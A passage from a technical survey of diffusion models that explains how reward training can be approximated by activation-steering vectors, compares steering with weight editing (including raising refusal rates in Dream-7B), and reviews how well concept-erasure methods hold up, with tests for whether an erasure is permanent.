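where $v_s$ is the velocity that the frozen model predicts with the vectors added, $v_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward-trained model's prediction, and $y$ is the prompt or an empty prompt. The loss contains no reward, although for Stable Diffusion 3.5 the researchers did use the reward on separate prompts to decide when to stop.

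The next table shows how much of each gain the vectors recovered on test prompts. "Averaged" vectors are the mean difference between the two models' activations, and "fitted" vectors minimise the loss above. Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 are open video models. The version of Wan2.2 used here solves visual puzzles, and a program checks its solutions.

| Model | Reward | Gain from reward training | Recovered by averaged vectors | Recovered by fitted vectors |
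|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 1.560 | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, no KL penalty | 1.693 | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text | 0.344 | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.271 | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 1.522 | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights trained | HPS | 0.054 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
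| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | HPSv3 | 1.309 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters, all weights trained | Puzzle score | 0.080 | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The vectors can exceed 100% because they approximate the trained model's predictions rather than its score, and the remaining mismatch can happen to raise the score. The video results are less certain than the image results. Meral and colleagues tried six reward-trained video models, but only these two had a measurable gain to recover, and the 95% interval for the puzzle model runs from 76% to 106%.

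Fitting took at most 17 GPU-hours on H100 processors for each image model and 70 for each video model. This is in addition to the original reward training, which has to come first because the vectors are fitted to imitate its results. For text rendering, 64 different prompts were enough. Vectors fitted at 512 pixels and 40 steps still recovered 92–98% of the gain at 768 and 1,024 pixels, and 85–101% with fewer steps or other guidance weights.

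The vectors also help with prompts that the original model often fails. The researchers tested them on GenEval prompts that the original model had failed with three seeds. With a fourth seed, the original model solved 14.9% of these prompts. Reward training raised this by 64 percentage points, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain. The vectors also solved 91.4% of the combinations of prompt and seed that GenEval training had fixed. The trained model solved 93.3% of the same cases when given a different seed, so the vectors reproduce its successes about as reliably as the trained model does with a new seed. The original model failed many of these prompts with all four seeds, although four failures don't show that it could never solve them.

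Three other fixed changes each gained less than 30% as much as the vectors: adding phrases about quality to the prompt, raising the guidance weight, and fitting one number for each of the network's gates. Random vectors of the same length lowered PickScore by 4.7 points.

Meral and colleagues also fitted vectors to small random weight changes with an effect similar to the trained LoRA's. These vectors reduced the loss by 44% for the PickScore model and 33% for the text model, compared with 87% and 69% for the real LoRAs. Reward training therefore seems to change the network in a way that a constant can approximate unusually well.

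### How one constant can spell different words

The same vectors for improving text rendering make one image show "Tacos Save Lives" and another "Fall Colors", even though the vectors contain neither phrase. The frozen network has to turn the same shift into different changes, and it does this partly in joint attention.

Suppose an image patch gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text tokens and the rest to the image. If all the text keys move by the same vector $\delta$, the new share $m'$ satisfies

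$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d},$$

where $q$ is the patch's query and $d$ its length. Take two patches that each give 20% of their attention to the text. If $q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d$ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, their shares become 40% and 8%. The first patch now takes in twice as much from the prompt, whatever the prompt happens to be. In the real model, normalisation makes the shift differ somewhat between text tokens, so the formula is only a simplified case.

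In cross-attention, image patches attend only to the text, so shifting every key by the same amount multiplies all the softmax terms by the same factor, which cancels out. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, adding a constant only to the key inputs recovered about 1% of the HPSv3 gain. Adding a constant to the whole text input of each cross-attention layer recovered 95%.

Meral and colleagues tested whether the improvement in Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes through this route. They replaced the text keys and values that the image patches attend to with those of the original model, computed on the same noisy state, and changed nothing else. The table shows how much of the gain remained.

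| What changed the original model | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted vectors | 20.5% | 10.5% |
| Reward training | 26.4% | 24.5% |

Most of the improvement disappeared in all four cases, but blocking the flow of information from the image to the text tokens left at least 84% of each gain.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers ran the reward-trained text model but took the text keys and values from the original model with the fitted text vectors added. The reward-trained model kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with only 44.0% with the PickScore vectors. The fitted text vectors evidently give the image patches much the same information as reward training does.

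A small subset of the vectors, with 35,328 numbers in total, recovered 89.5% of the gain in text rendering and 73.7% of the gain in PickScore. This subset covers only text tokens, in the prompted pass and the first half of the steps. Using vectors only in the prompted pass worked slightly better than using them in both passes, because guidance subtracts the unprompted pass and so cancels part of the shift.

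### What averaging misses

For PickScore, averaging the difference in activations gives a vector that points in roughly the right direction but is too short. For text rendering, the direction is also wrong. Stretching the averaged vectors to the length of the fitted ones raised their gain from 0.074 to only 0.201, compared with 0.325 for the fitted vectors. When Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors along the average, the remainder still gained 0.312.

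The researchers also averaged the changes that the LoRA makes at each block, which is similar to Kunda and colleagues' conversion. This average closed 62.5% of the squared difference between the original and PickScore-trained predictions, but only 30.8% for the text model. Fitted vectors closed 88.4% and 68.9%, respectively. An average gives the most weight to the largest changes inside the network, which may have little influence on the letters in the image, whereas fitting compares the predictions themselves.

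Two vectors fitted for text rendering from different starting values produced nearly the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33. We therefore shouldn't treat any single fitted vector as the only direction for spelling.

### The side effects come along

Fitted vectors reproduce all the effects of reward training on the predictions, including the damage. The next table compares the vectors with the two PickScore-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each value is a share of the original model's value. Colour is the variance of the colour channels, and variety is how much images for one prompt differ between seeds.

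| | Colour, trained weights | Colour, vectors | Variety, trained weights | Variety, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 55.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Without KL penalty | 37.9% | 37.7% | 45.6% | 45.7% |

Moving the change from the weights to the activations doesn't preserve variety. A simple colour adjustment that imitated the trained model recovered only 8% of its gain in score, so muted colours explain little of that gain.

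### Training the vectors by reward

The vectors can also be trained directly, without changing any weights. Meral and colleagues did this with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, starting the vectors from zero. The trained vectors achieved 103.6% of the PickScore model's gain and 104.6% of the text model's gain. In pairwise comparisons by 25 people, images made with these vectors won 62% and 65% of the time against the original model and 52% against the reward-trained models, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

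This is stronger evidence than the fits, because the vectors had no trained model to copy. It also suggests that the missing 5–10% in the fits comes from the fitting rather than the use of constants. But the method still needs a lot of compute, as reward training does. The two runs took 123 and 183 GPU-hours on B200 processors, because the model still has to generate and score many images.

### Where a constant falls short

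Constant vectors work less well when the model has to learn something new. Meral and colleagues invented six people, made ten pictures of each, and trained a DreamBooth LoRA for each person on FLUX.1-dev. They fitted two replacements to each LoRA: a set of constant vectors and a much smaller LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in facial similarity, and the small LoRA recovered 81–91%. For four public DreamBooth LoRAs, the ranges were 73–95% and 94–100%, respectively.

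The vectors reproduced a subject's general appearance but lost details, such as the painted face of a toy cat. Some images of the invented people showed someone who looked similar but was clearly a different person. A face requires different changes in different places, and the original model has no ready-made version of that particular face for the vectors to move towards.

For the reward-trained image models, the same comparison showed no detectable difference between the vectors and an equally small LoRA. A full-sized LoRA fitted to the PickScore model's predictions did slightly better, gaining 1.57 points in an evaluation where the vectors gained 1.47 and the trained model gained 1.61. Changes that depend on the input therefore seem to account for a small part of the gain.

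The paper's title, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, goes further than this evidence. The experiments show that constants are enough for most of the gain, but Meral and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights need such constants to work. All eight models were also trained with policy gradients, so it is unknown whether constants can imitate models trained on preference pairs or by sending the reward's gradient back through the run.

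### Controlling style with activations or a LoRA

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained two ways of adding an Art Nouveau style to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same pictures and number of training steps. One was a LoRA with 0.80 million parameters. The other was a steering module with 0.88 million, which leaves the weights frozen and adds

$$s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma(c)\odot\tilde h+\beta(c)\big)$$

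to the activations. Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, and $c$ is a list of 16 numbers that a small network computes from the prompt. The functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ turn this list into a scale and a shift for each layer, $f(t)$ is small early in the run and rises near the end, and the user sets the strength $s$. The added amount therefore depends on both the prompt and the image, unlike a fixed vector.

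Wu and Summa compared the methods when their outputs were nearly equally similar to the unmodified image, as measured with CLIP. Style shift is the increase in CLIP similarity to Art Nouveau pictures.

| Similarity to the original, steering and LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA | Advantage of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 and 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 and 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
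| 0.867 and 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

In the last row, the LoRA's images stayed closer to the originals, so part of the 80% advantage comes from imperfect matching. The paper's introduction gives a smaller advantage of 30–36%. Neither figure is precise, because the comparison with LoRA covers only one style and has no human ratings.

The steering module was also easier to adjust. In all four styles tested, each increase in strength produced more style and less similarity to the original. With the LoRA, similarity dropped sharply between three-quarters and full strength, and raising the strength to 1.5 times full no longer reliably added style.

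Wu and Summa give three reasons for the difference. The module works through one short list of numbers, it changes activations instead of weights, and it acts mostly in the late steps, which change appearance more than layout. The LoRA acts throughout the run. When they removed the module's timing function, the module, like the LoRA, disrupted the content and behaved irregularly at high strengths. A host can switch a LoRA on partway through a run, and comparing the module with such a LoRA would help to separate the effect of timing from the effects of the other two factors.

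### Refusals in a diffusion language model

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, found the opposite result for text: editing weights did better than steering. They start with an ordinary steering vector $v$, the average difference in activations between answers that refuse a harmful request and answers that comply. They then use it to decide which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to edit. For each component with weights $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$, they compute

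$$g_i=\cos(v,\,W_i\mu_i),$$

which is positive if the component usually pushes towards refusal and negative if it pushes away. The weight change is

$$\Delta W_i=\lambda_i\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\,\frac{(W_i^\top v)^\top}{\|W_i^\top v\|},\qquad \lambda_i=\text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i|-a,\,0)}{b}.$$

The settings $a$ and $b$ control how many components change and by how much. With $a=b=0.2$, a component with $g=0.5$ gets $\lambda=1.5$, one with $g=-0.3$ gets $\lambda=-0.5$, and one with $g=0.1$ does not change. The edit strengthens or weakens what a component already contributes along $v$, so it has little effect on inputs where that contribution is small. The edit requires no training.

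Sun and colleagues tried this on Dream-7B. In the table, safety is the refusal rate averaged over two kinds of attack, and utility is average accuracy on common sense, mathematics and programming.

| Method | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.5% | 33.8% |
| Steering, strength 0.18 | 72.0% | 4.6% |
| Steering, strength 0.20 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Steering, strength 0.22 | 42.0% | 0.1% |
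| Weight editing | 88.0% | 18.8% |

Weight editing was clearly better, but the model still lost almost half of its utility, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. The original model already refused every request from one of the two attacks, so safety improved only against the other. The figures come from a single run.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The difference is partly due to how the researchers found their vectors. The Dream experiment used averaged vectors and set their strength by hand. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaged vectors recovered only 12% of the gain on GenEval and 22% on text, while fitted vectors recovered about 95%. Sun and colleagues didn't try fitted vectors, so their result is evidence only against steering with averaged vectors in Dream.

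A badly chosen steering strength does more harm when the vector is added repeatedly. In Dream, the vector was added at each of 16 denoising steps, and the useful strengths were 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 in ordinary language models. At 0.22, the text collapsed. Sun and colleagues cite this compounding as a reason to edit weights, since an edit needs no adjustment for each step. But edited weights also act at every step, so repetition alone can't explain their advantage. A more important reason may be that steering adds its full amount to every token, even when the text is already a refusal.

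Meral and colleagues' vectors also act at every step, but they don't cause such a collapse. Their fitting loss covers noise levels from the whole run and penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, so the strength is right from the start.

The weight edit was also more selective, because it changed chosen components while steering changed every block. Sun and colleagues examined this on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an ordinary language model, with a steering method that selects individual units. At its strongest setting, this method reached 87.5% safety and 16.0% utility, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% for weight editing. At a weaker setting, its utility was slightly higher than weight editing's, at 30.2%, but its safety fell to 77.2%. Each method chose its own components, so the remaining gap could come from that choice or from the kind of edit. To find out which, one would have to steer exactly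 the components that the weight edit changes.

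## Testing whether a change lasts

A weight edit and an activation edit can produce the same pictures in a test but behave differently later, when conditions change. A user may describe the concept without naming it, or supply part of a picture, as in inpainting, so that the model no longer starts from pure noise. The host may change the seed, the sampler or the number of steps. Someone may train the weights further for an unrelated purpose, such as adding a new style. The owner may publish the weights, after which the owner no longer controls the code that runs them.

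| What changes | Reworded prompt | New seed or sampler | Picture supplied by the user | Further training | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output: filtering and selection | Yes, if the scorer recognises the fault | Yes | Yes | Usually, since the scorer needs only images | No |
| Trajectory: guidance and search | Usually, though a search has to run again | Usually, but a new sampler may need new settings | Partly, because the run skips its early steps | Often, after retuning | No |
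| Representation: text embeddings | Only if the edit covers the new wording | Usually | Poorly, because the picture bypasses the text | Only while the embeddings keep their meaning | No |
| Representation: activations in the image network | Often | Usually, after a check of the strength | Possibly | Only while the activations keep their meaning | No, unless someone merges the edit into the weights |
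| Weights: only the response to a prompt | Often not | Often not | No | Not reliably | Yes |
| Weights: the ability to draw the concept | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Not reliably | Yes |

The last column is determined by where each change is made, while the others describe tendencies that may not hold for a particular model. "Yes" under release means only that the downloaded file contains the change. An adapter distributed as a separate file doesn't count, because the recipient can leave it out. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) excluded such modules from its comparison for this reason.

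An intervention that survives one kind of change may not survive another. *SafeRedir* (2026) redirects prompt embeddings and was trained on images made in 50 steps. Its forgetting rate stayed above 97% when the number of steps varied from 25 to 250. It is therefore safe to change the number of steps within that range, but releasing the weights without the redirection code would still be unsafe.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

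Concept erasure is a good test case because its effects are claimed to last the longest. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways it could work. Avoidance steers the model away from the concept when prompted for it, though the model can still generate it. Destruction makes the model unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input.

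Suppose someone has erased churches. The prompt "a church" now gives a meadow, which fits either explanation. If the model instead receives a half-finished image with the outline of a steeple, a model that only avoids churches will probably sharpen the outline into a church. A model that has lost the ability will turn it into something else. In symbols, avoidance makes

$$P(\text{church}\mid\text{prompt})$$

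small but can leave

$$P(\text{church}\mid\text{prompt},\,x_t)$$

high when the noisy state $x_t$ already resembles a church. Destruction makes both small. Ordinary erasure benchmarks measure only the first probability.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. Besides UCE and two versions of ESD, which the previous sections described, they included:

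- RECE, which edits cross-attention weights like UCE but also looks for embeddings that still produce the concept and removes those.
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that still work and then trains the model against them.
- Gradient ascent, which trains the model to denoise pictures of the concept badly.
- Task vectors, which first train a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then change the original weights in the opposite direction.

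Task-vector editing changes the weights to $\theta-1.75\,(\theta_c-\theta)$, where $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_c$ are the weights of the trained copy. If training raises a weight from 0.20 to 0.22, the edit lowers the original 0.20 to 0.165.

To test for avoidance, the researchers ran the original model for 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then had the erased model complete the unfinished image. A classifier checked the completed images for the concept. It recognised the concept in 78.0% of the images that the original model completed itself.

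| Method | Plain prompt | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, U-Net | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
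| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when tested with plain prompts. After a ten-step start, however, UCE completes the erased concept about four-fifths as often as the original model, while gradient ascent almost never does. The methods that best resist completing the erased concept also damage other concepts most. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of UCE's images and 52.2% of those from gradient ascent.

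General damage can't explain all of gradient ascent's result, because completions of the erased concept fell much further than completions of unrelated concepts. It is harder to tell how much knowledge the other methods leave behind, because Lu and colleagues had no model that had never seen the concept for comparison. Such a model might also complete a clear outline of a church. This objection is weaker for the five-step test, where the unfinished image contains much less information.

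Inpainting gives a less clear result. The researchers masked a square in the centre of a picture of the concept and used each erased model to fill it. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But it scored the whole image, and the mask covered only 19% of it, so the classifier could often recognise the concept from the uncovered part. Inside the mask, the CLIP score for the concept was 29.5 with the original model, 26.9 with UCE, 24.8 with gradient ascent, 23.9 with the U-Net version of ESD and 22.7 with STEREO. By this measure ESD erased the concept more thoroughly than gradient ascent, although the completion test gave the opposite result.

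Lu and colleagues also examined what replaced the concept as they strengthened each edit. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD produced varied images, as if the prompt had lost its influence. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, but they warn that a method based on avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. STEREO doesn't fit either category neatly, because it resisted completion after 5 steps but much less well after 10.

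### Ordinary prompts, seeds and samplers

An erased concept can return without any deliberate attempt to recover it. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested this with indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which don't mention a horse but usually produce one. Averaged over five erased objects, the object still appeared in 24.5% of cases with SEOT, which edits text embeddings, and in 3.5% with STEREO.

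Synonyms cause similar failures. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced nudity for 20% of a set of ordinary prompts after ESD had erased "nudity" from it. The edit had changed the model's predictions considerably for "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic".

Whether an erased concept returns also depends on the seed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took prompts that had produced no forbidden content with a benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the starting noise. The concept came back in up to 55% of the new images, depending on the erasure method. If a concept returns for 10% of seeds, a benchmark with one seed per prompt misses the failure 90% of the time, and one with 20 seeds per prompt misses it 12% of the time.

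Even an ordinary change of sampler can bring back an erased concept. In Lu and colleagues' tests, erased concepts almost never appeared with the deterministic sampler that models usually use. With two standard samplers that add noise at each step, the classifier recognised them in 13–14% of images from the U-Net version of ESD, 17–18% from UCE and 20–21% from the cross-attention version of ESD. Evidently, erasure had blocked the usual sampling path to the concept but not other paths nearby.

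Optimised inputs or light retraining can restore erased concepts that stay absent under ordinary prompts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the model on harmless data can restore them by accident.

### Why thorough erasure damages related concepts

Wang and colleagues give a geometric reason for the trade-off between robustness and retention. Each prompt for a horse produces a point in the network's activation space, and together these points form a region. Prompts for donkeys and ponies form regions that partly overlap it. They define $\kappa$ as the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy, and estimate it as the share of the target's points that lie close to a point from a neighbouring concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\kappa$ is about 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

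Suppose that an erasure method must bring the probability of a horse below $\varepsilon$ for every prompt. The argument assumes that the probability changes smoothly with the activations, by at most $L$ for each unit of movement. To lower it from 1 to $\varepsilon$, the edit must therefore move the activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. In the overlapping part of the region, the same movement affects donkeys and ponies. The average change $\gamma$ in the activations of other concepts then satisfies

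$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

With the same $L$, the minimum damage is three times as large for horses as for castles. Allowing the horse to appear 10% of the time lowers this minimum by only a tenth.

None of the thirteen methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO's average preservation score for related concepts was 18.0, compared with 85.1 for SEOT. STEREO's score fell as the overlap between concepts grew, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs.

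But the bound gives only the smallest possible damage, and STEREO probably does much more damage than necessary. Castles overlap little with their neighbours, yet erasing them still destroyed most of the model's ability to draw palaces and fortresses. A better method could erase such a concept with less damage. The estimate of $\kappa$ also uses only one layer, with activations averaged over the image, so two concepts that overlap there may be easier to separate elsewhere in the network. Using a different text encoder doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the damage, though. Five targets showed no measurable overlap in FLUX's text encoder, and erasing concepts still selectively damaged their neighbours.

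Better targeting can reduce the damage. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) proposes TRUST, which trains only the neurons linked to the target and updates that selection during training, because a fixed selection becomes outdated as the weights change. In tests by Wang and colleagues, TRUST balanced the trade-off better than many methods but didn't eliminate it. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) warns that pursuing robustness alone leads to erasing too much. In one of its examples, erasing garbage trucks also makes a model worse at generating tow trucks.

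### Defences from 2026

Komaei Koma and colleagues address the failures that depend on the seed. Most erasure methods draw random noise during training, and much of it wouldn't have produced the concept anyway. Their method generates an image from each noise vector $z$ and uses a classifier's confidence $A(z)$ that the concept is present to weight the loss:

$$w(z)=\frac{A(z)}{\text{mean}(A)}.$$

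If the classifier's confidences for four noise vectors are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, dividing each by the mean of 0.25 gives training weights of 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Any seed whose result the classifier doesn't recognise therefore gets no weight. This is equivalent to training on a tilted distribution of seeds with $\log A$ as the reward, where $A$ is the confidence. Adding this weighting to four existing methods reduced the return of nudity with new seeds by 67.2% on average and improved resistance to adversarial prompts. With some methods, it erased slightly less but preserved other concepts much better, so it partly traded erasure for preservation as well as improving the balance between them.

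AEGIS addresses synonyms. Instead of reversing guidance for a single word, as ESD does, Li and colleagues search for an embedding near the centre of the whole concept and reverse guidance for that. They also limit how far training moves the weights from their original values. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ the direction away from the original weights $\theta_0$. When an erasure step would move the weights further away, AEGIS uses

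$$g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{g_e\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, if $g_e=(-2,1)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$, the full correction at $\omega=1$ removes the part of $g_e$ that conflicts with $g_r$, leaving $(0,1)$. Training starts with $\omega=0$ and raises it gradually.

For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, three adversarial tests recovered the concept at most 12% of the time with AEGIS, 20% with SalUn and 46% with STEREO. FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) was 17.4 with AEGIS, 33.6 with SalUn and 18.3 with STEREO, compared with 16.7 for the original model. AEGIS improves on these earlier methods in both resisting recovery and preserving image quality. But the two goals still conflict, because using the full correction from the start improved FID only from 17.43 to 17.31 and raised recovery in one test from 8% to 14%. AEGIS was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the highest recovery rate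 for nudity was 36%.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, try to remove the ability to draw the concept as well as the response to its name. They pair each picture that contains the concept with an edited one that doesn't, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic picture of the same scene. They add noise to the painting, and train the network so that its clean estimate is the realistic picture. In the straight-line notation, the noise it should predict is

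$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{x_t-(1-t)\,x_{\text{realistic}}}{t}.$$

Suppose a value is 0.8 in the painting and 0.2 in the realistic picture, the noise is −0.4 and $t=0.5$. The painting's noisy value is 0.2, and the network learns to predict noise of 0.2 instead of −0.4, which makes the clean estimate 0.2, as in the realistic picture. The network learns this with both the prompt and an empty prompt. A further loss keeps its predictions on the realistic pictures close to those of the original model.

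The table gives results for Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six of the tests use prompts or text embeddings to check for the style, and the last uses no text.

| Method | Plain prompt | Highest rate in six text-based tests | Test without text | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 96% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
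| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

STEREO resisted prompts but left the model able to produce the style. VisualErase passed all seven tests, with an FID close to the original model's. Its highest recovery rates were 8% for one celebrity and 0.1% for nudity. These are the best results of this group, but they cover only one style, one person and nudity on one old model. Xiang and colleagues also developed the text-free test themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. None of the seven tests involves training the model further.

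Published recovery rates are hard to compare between papers. For STEREO, tested on Van Gogh's style with the same adversarial test, Li and colleagues report a 30% recovery rate and Xiang and colleagues report 0%. Differences in training settings, prompts or classifiers could explain this. Researchers proposing a new defence should therefore test it and its competitors under the same conditions, as both papers do. The new defence's advantage over its competitors is more informative than its absolute recovery rate.

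Chatthee and colleagues give priority to preserving related concepts. Their method, PPAA, pushes the erased concept's cross-attention representation away from its old value only up to a set limit, and keeps part of its original similarity to a general concept such as "person". After erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, PPAA changed ordinary images far less than STEREO did, scoring 1.43 against STEREO's 139.47 on a measure where lower is better. But one adversarial test recovered nudity 20% of the time with PPAA and 4% with STEREO, and another recovered it 83% of the time with PPAA and 8% with STEREO. In a small test on FLUX with three concepts, PPAA erased almost as completely as ESD and did much less damage, but those results don't cover robustness.

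AEGIS and VisualErase ease the trade-off when retention is measured by image quality on ordinary captions. FID and CLIP scores on those captions don't show whether a model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style can still imitate Monet's, which is the kind of ability Wang and colleagues' argument implies would be damaged. There is less evidence on whether erasure survives further training. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a defence based on memorisation and reports that it resists retraining better than earlier methods, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests.

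### Checks before calling a change permanent

The following checks are a minimum for an erased concept. Each one needs the original model's result on the same inputs for comparison.

1. Use prompts that name the concept, prompts with synonyms, and prompts that only imply it. Report the three groups separately.
2. Use at least 20 new seeds per prompt, none of them from training or tuning. Even 300 images without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1%.
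3. Repeat the test with a deterministic sampler, a sampler that adds noise, and at least two different numbers of steps.
4. Let the erased model complete images that the original model has begun, from an early and a later step. For inpainting, score only the part that the erased model filled in.
5. Measure the closest related concepts as well as unrelated ones. Have people check a sample for broken images.
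6. Ask a team that did not design the erasure to test it with adversarial inputs, under controlled access for harmful concepts.
7. Fine-tune a copy on harmless data of the kind that later users are likely to have, then repeat the earlier checks. Include unrelated prompts, because in *Unstable Unlearning* an erased car came back in response to "A photo of an airplane".
8. Load the exact files for release on a clean machine with standard code. This shows whether the result depended on a filter, an adapter or a modified sampler that recipients won't have.

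A change that fails only the seventh check may still be good enough for a hosted model whose weights only the owner can train. For a public release, the owner should describe the concept as erased from that particular file and expect that others can bring it back.

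## Choosing a level for a given failure

When a model gets a prompt wrong, the first useful experiment is to rerun the prompt with many new seeds, because a model that draws six apples correctly in a third of its images needs a different fix from one that never does.

### Measuring how often the model succeeds

1. Have a person look at the failed images, in case the automatic scorer is wrong. Then try a clearer prompt.
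2. Collect about 50 failing prompts and generate 16 new images for each. Leave out the original failures, because counting them makes the model look worse than it is. At an assumed 2 GPU-seconds per image, the 800 images take 27 minutes on one processor.
3. Count the correct images for each prompt separately, since an average can hide a group of prompts that never succeed.
4. Generate another 100 images for each prompt that had no correct image. Zero out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 17%. Zero out of 116 lowers that limit to 2.5%.
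5. Simplify the prompts that still fail, one part at a time. If the model can put a cat to the left of a dog but never a laptop to the left of a pizza, it has the skill but doesn't apply it to that prompt.

| Result | What to try first | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 16 images are correct | Select from several images | Strong, if the scorer is accurate |
| 1 to 4 of 16 are correct | Search or guidance | Mixed: both can help, but search often beats best-of-n by only a few points on images |
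| Almost none are correct, but simpler versions work | Steer activations or train on a reward | Good for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, thinner elsewhere |
| The model can't draw the subject in any prompt | Train on examples | Good for new people and objects on FLUX.1-dev |
| The content must never appear | Combine levels and test persistence | Little direct evidence on combinations |

The cut-offs are rules of thumb. At a success rate of 30%, best-of-4 with a perfect scorer gives a correct image 76% of the time. At 10%, it does so only 34% of the time, and a 90% chance of getting a correct image requires generating 22. Someone who needs a single poster can do that, but 22 images per request may be too many for a busy service. The order of the steps is also a rule of thumb, because the evidence supports the individual remedies but not the procedure as a whole.

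Before training on a reward, one should check how many correct images the training might break. Meral and colleagues compared the original and reward-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same prompts and seeds. On GenEval, training fixed 641 of 749 failures and, judging by the reported success rates, broke about 25 of 1,463 correct images. On text rendering, it fixed 1,382 of 2,399 failures but broke about 116 of 655 correct images, or 18%. Some of these breaks are due to chance, because the trained model spells many phrases correctly with some seeds and not others. Still, an operator who mostly receives prompts that the original model handles well could lose more than the average score suggests.

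### A wrong number of objects

Counting is a useful case to work through because researchers have tried to fix it at several levels.

Rewording the prompt does little to correct the number of objects in an image. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) reports a human evaluation of images of 1 to 15 objects from leading models of the time, in which every model had difficulty producing the right number. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) listed every object separately in the prompt, which raised the share of exactly correct counts from 20.0% to 25.8%.

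One study traced much of the error in object counts to the starting noise. It combined 100 seeds with 3,000 prompts, using a FLUX.1-dev model trained on 5,000 synthetic drawings. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, each seed tended to produce certain numbers of objects, often regardless of the number requested. With the same seed, the objects also appeared in nearly the same places from prompt to prompt.

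The diagnostic procedure could also include running the same seeds with "four apples" and "six apples". If a seed gives five apples both times, the noise is determining the count. An operator could then keep a list of seeds that tend to give each number. Zhao and colleagues think searching for good seeds takes too much compute because it can require thousands of images. But 5,000 images at 2 GPU-seconds each take only 2.8 GPU-hours, and one search is enough if the seeds work for many prompts.

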